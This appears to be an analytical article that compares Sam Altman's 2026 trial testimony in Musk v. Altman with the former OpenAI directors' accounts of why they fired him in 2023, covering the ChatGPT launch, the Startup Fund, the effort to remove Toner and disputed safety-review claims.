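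Molo then named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled people: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. This reply is weak, because he was a defendant in the case, Sutskever had given evidence only the day before, and it is difficult to disagree with testimony without knowing what it was. He may have meant that he had not followed the details. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) describes him as unaware of some specific accusations.

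A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and one under cross-examination cannot simply decline a question, as Altman had when The Verge asked why the board had fired him. Under this pressure, he admitted to the occasional lie and confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. He had not mentioned that interest in 2023, when he told a Senate committee that he had no equity in the company. But an oath gives much less assurance that a statement such as "I was not trying to deceive the board" is true, because his intentions would be very hard to prove.

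Altman also had more to lose at the trial than in any interview. Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job, and Wang noted that a loss could disrupt OpenAI's plans to go public later in the year. The judge had said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. If Altman had agreed that the board fired him for lying, he would have given Musk's lawyers their strongest point for the closing argument. His concessions are therefore better evidence than his denials, which carry little weight.

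Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jurors that lawyers' questions are not evidence, and that she quickly stopped Molo when he brought up the New Yorker profile. Press reports of the cross-examination dealt much more with whether people had called Altman a liar than with what he had told the board on a given date. Savitt complained to reporters afterwards that his client had been given "no real opportunity to defend oneself" against a man "barking at you like a dog". But Savitt questioned Altman again after Molo had finished, and could have taken him through the directors' complaints then.

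Altman was more forthcoming about his terms for coming back. He testified that he had been so upset that he almost refused, but that he was "willing to run back into a burning building to try to save it". One key condition was that the old board leave and that OpenAI appoint a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". He had earlier told Bloomberg that he regretted this demand that every director quit.

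The condition was awkward to describe at this trial because the board's job was to supervise him. Molo pressed him on it and on whether Nadella had approved the new directors. He then played the clip from the Lex Fridman Podcast in which Altman concedes that the board could not enforce his firing. When Savitt questioned him again, Altman pointed out that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, Luciano-Adams reported. That is formally correct, but it does not address his concession on the podcast.

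Molo also pointed out that Altman now sat on the board that chooses the chief executive, and asked whether he would ever fire himself. Altman said, "I have no current plans to do so."

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors had answered questions only about the time limit, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported from the verdict form. They therefore never had to decide whether they believed Altman. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

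## The former directors' versions compared with Altman's

The former directors have told their side less often than Altman has told his, but in more detail. Toner and McCauley defended the firing in The Economist on 26 May 2024, and two days later Toner gave her first long account in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Both later gave recorded depositions, which the jury at the Musk trial watched in May 2026.

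Sutskever wrote a memo about Altman for the independent directors in 2023. He answered lawyers' questions about it in a deposition on 1 October 2025 and testified in court on 11 May 2026. The memo was 52 pages long, according to the deposition and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever sent the directors a separate memo criticising Brockman, so a higher page count for his "memos" may include that one. D'Angelo, who also voted to fire Altman but stayed on the board, has not given a comparable public account.

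All these witnesses have interests at stake. Toner and McCauley have to defend their much-criticised decision to fire Altman. Sutskever runs a rival AI company, but he also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties to OpenAI make it harder to attribute his evidence against Altman to self-interest.

### Why they fired him

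Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". She said the directors' phrase "a pattern of behavior" referred to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune). McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

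On the podcast, Toner said that the directors had struggled with this for years and had tried to fix it with better structures and processes. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives told them that they couldn't trust Altman either. The executives used the phrase "psychological abuse", said he would not change, and sent screenshots to support their accounts. Toner did not name the two, but later evidence points to Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati.

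Altman's suggestion that the directors feared AGI is hard to reconcile with this. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner denied that a technological advance had frightened them. But AGI did figure in their thinking. The two executives said Altman was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to it, and Sutskever testified that his conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The directors seem to have cared so much about his honesty partly because they thought the company would build AGI. Altman's version includes the worry about AGI but omits the complaint about honesty, so the two sides contradict each other on motive.

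His other explanation, misunderstanding, is easier to reconcile with theirs. Sutskever's memo begins by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the lie was in one episode, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman's conflict-averse management, a fault Altman admitted in April 2026. But a person who gives two colleagues incompatible assurances usually knows that one of the assurances is wrong.

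Altman's version gets some support from how long Sutskever had wanted him out. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year and was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got when directors left in 2023. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist*, also describes "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board", along with particular occasions when directors felt misled. The October conversations therefore persuaded some directors, but Sutskever had made up his mind earlier, although his reason was the same one he gave the others.

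Hagey relied on insiders, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of an extract from the book. Sutskever said he had not spoken to her for the article that Musk's lawyers showed him. He confirmed its statement that he had been waiting for the right board, but denied that he had expected staff to cheer the firing, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Her account is valuable, but less reliable about what people were thinking than about what they did.

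The New Yorker investigation also covers complaints about Altman from outside the board. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei had left OpenAI years before the firing to found Anthropic, a competitor. His memos are evidence that the distrust did not start with the 2023 board, but they come from someone who had fallen out with Altman.

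### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said the board had no advance notice: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She told the jury much the same, and Daily Journal reported that she added she was used to the board not being informed. McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch.

Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time and took no part in the firing, supports them. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a disinterested witness at his trial. But her account agrees with those of two directors without such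 ties to him.

Altman's claim to have "a different memory and interpretation" could mean that he remembers telling the directors about the launch, which would contradict all three women. It could also mean that he merely thinks a modest release did not need the board's attention, in which case he accepts their facts but disputes their importance. His concession that he never told them it would be a huge deal fits the second reading, as would a passing remark about a chat product that went largely unnoticed. For his memory to carry as much weight as theirs, he would need to say what he told the board and when.

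I think people make too much of the ChatGPT example. The board deserved to be told about it even if nobody at OpenAI foresaw its success, but a chief executive who underrates a product and fails to mention it has not necessarily deceived anyone. The complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in young AI companies, is more serious if true. Toner said Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the fund, even though he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

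Toner did not say that Altman made money from the fund, and a fund's legal owner does not necessarily receive its profits. Altman might have regarded the ownership as a formality. The directors would still have wanted to know about it, because they, not he, were responsible for deciding whether an interest created a conflict. McCauley also spoke of the board's concern that Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts.

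Altman does not appear to have given a detailed answer about the fund when discussing the firing. In his general reply to Toner's interview, he said he disagreed with her recollection, but not whether he had told the board about the fund or thought there was nothing to tell. He admitted in court to an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. That is a different holding, but it weakens the claim that he had no financial interest at all.

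### The attempt to remove Toner

Both sides agree that Altman tried to get Toner off the board. In October 2023, she had co-written a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. She said on the podcast that the paper's substance had nothing to do with the firing. The problem, she said, was that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out.

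McCauley testified more specifically that Altman had misled another director by making it seem that McCauley wanted Toner removed. She can speak directly about what she wanted, but she did not hear the conversation, so her evidence depends on the other director having reported it correctly.

Altman had some reason to object to the paper. Sutskever, who would soon vote to fire him, found it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave the board, and at least once Sutskever said he was in favour. Toner's seat was therefore at risk when she voted, though she says the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman before he tried to remove her.

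But a chief executive can argue openly for a director's removal without inventing support from another director. Altman regrets how he went about it but denies having been "sneaky", and does not say what he told the others. The two sides describe the same campaign and contradict each other only on whether he lied during it. Whether he lied was what mattered to the directors, because they relied on each other's views to make decisions.

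### What he said about safety reviews

Toner also said that "on multiple occasions" Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well they were working. Murati gave the best evidence for a particular incident. It involved an internal safety board that reviewed models before release and GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model.

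Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go through this review. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that she used a milder term than lying, calling this a "misalignment" between the two men.

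Sutskever had included the incident in his memo, but he said in his deposition that he had not spoken to Kwon. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He also wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested in the memo that directors talk to several named people, but did not know whether anyone had.

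The case against Altman is weaker because much of the memo came through one person, and the directors seem to have made little effort to check it. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no facts that changed his view. Murati has also now given her first-hand account of the GPT-4 Turbo matter under oath.

Her testimony is about what Altman told her, however, while Toner's complaint is about what he told the board. Hagey's reporting helps connect the two. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a brief summary of Hagey's book, says directors discovered that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for GPT-4 enhancements and had not disclosed a Microsoft test in India. If that is right, the directors had their own examples to support Toner's complaint. But a summary of a book is weak support, and press accounts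 of the trial do not include Altman's own version of these approvals.

Speaking for the new board, Taylor answered Toner's podcast remarks by repeating WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not driven the firing. This does not rebut her complaint that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, since a director can object to that while thinking the products safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofits, made a similar point in court. He said that, assuming Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said it needed none, a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be harmless.

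### Secrecy before the firing and silence after it

The former directors don't deny that they hid their plans from Altman. Toner said it was clear to the four who fired him that once he had "any inkling" of those plans, he would do everything he could to undermine the board and stop them. They told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions about his conduct "disappear".

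Toner said the directors had discussed the matter "very intensively" for several weeks. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Both descriptions may be fair, because a board can spend weeks discussing whether to fire someone and very little time checking the evidence or planning for the next day. Altman largely agrees with Sutskever that inexperience was to blame.

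None of this explains why the directors would not give Altman their reasons once they had fired him. He testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not go into why, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The directors no longer needed to surprise him, but they may have been following legal advice or protecting the executives who had talked to them. If people at OpenAI feared retaliation, as Toner says, that was a serious concern, because Altman would quickly have traced detailed examples to Murati.

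That would be an understandable reason for saying little, but it badly weakened the directors' position. Altman could truthfully tell staff and investors that he had not heard any specifics, and the directors could offer only their own word in response. The two sides agree on what happened here but disagree about whether Altman deserved an explanation. His complaint is strong even if the firing was justified.

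### The weekend talks

Altman's charge that the directors deceived him on the Sunday is the hardest to check. Toner discussed that weekend on the podcast but did not answer the charge. She said people inside OpenAI heard that either Altman would return immediately, with no accountability and a new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. They heard that these were the only two options, but neither happened. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". The reports were secondhand, but they are consistent with Altman campaigning as well as waiting for a deal.

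Sutskever's testimony gives Altman's charge some indirect support. He said in his deposition that on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, the remaining directors met Anthropic's leaders about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other, and said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

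So at about the time when, by Altman's account, directors were assuring him that he was coming back, they had at least listened to a plan for someone else to run OpenAI. This doesn't prove that they deceived him. A board that might not reach a deal with one person has good reason to consider alternatives, and the directors who spoke to Altman may have meant what they said at the time. But they can hardly have regarded his return as settled, and if they told him it was, he has good grounds for complaint. Their public accounts neither confirm nor deny that they gave him that assurance.

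### The case for bringing him back

Altman's defenders can point out that two of the people who supplied the evidence against him soon wanted him back. Sutskever expressed regret, signed the staff letter and voted to reinstate him. Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, was trying to bring him back within days.

Neither has withdrawn the criticism. Sutskever testified in court that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying. His regret is good evidence that the firing went badly, but it doesn't show that he had come to trust Altman.

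Murati has given a similar explanation. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to get Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She had testified to the same danger at the trial, where she also described the distrust Altman had created among his executives. Toner was unimpressed, testifying that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win and had not realised that her own choice would decide it.

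In his reply to Toner, Taylor said the new board was "disappointed" that she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the staff's overwhelming support for Altman's return. He did not dispute any of her examples. His argument, like Murati's, is about what OpenAI needed once the firing threw it into crisis. The former directors could accept all of it and still believe Altman had not been honest with them.
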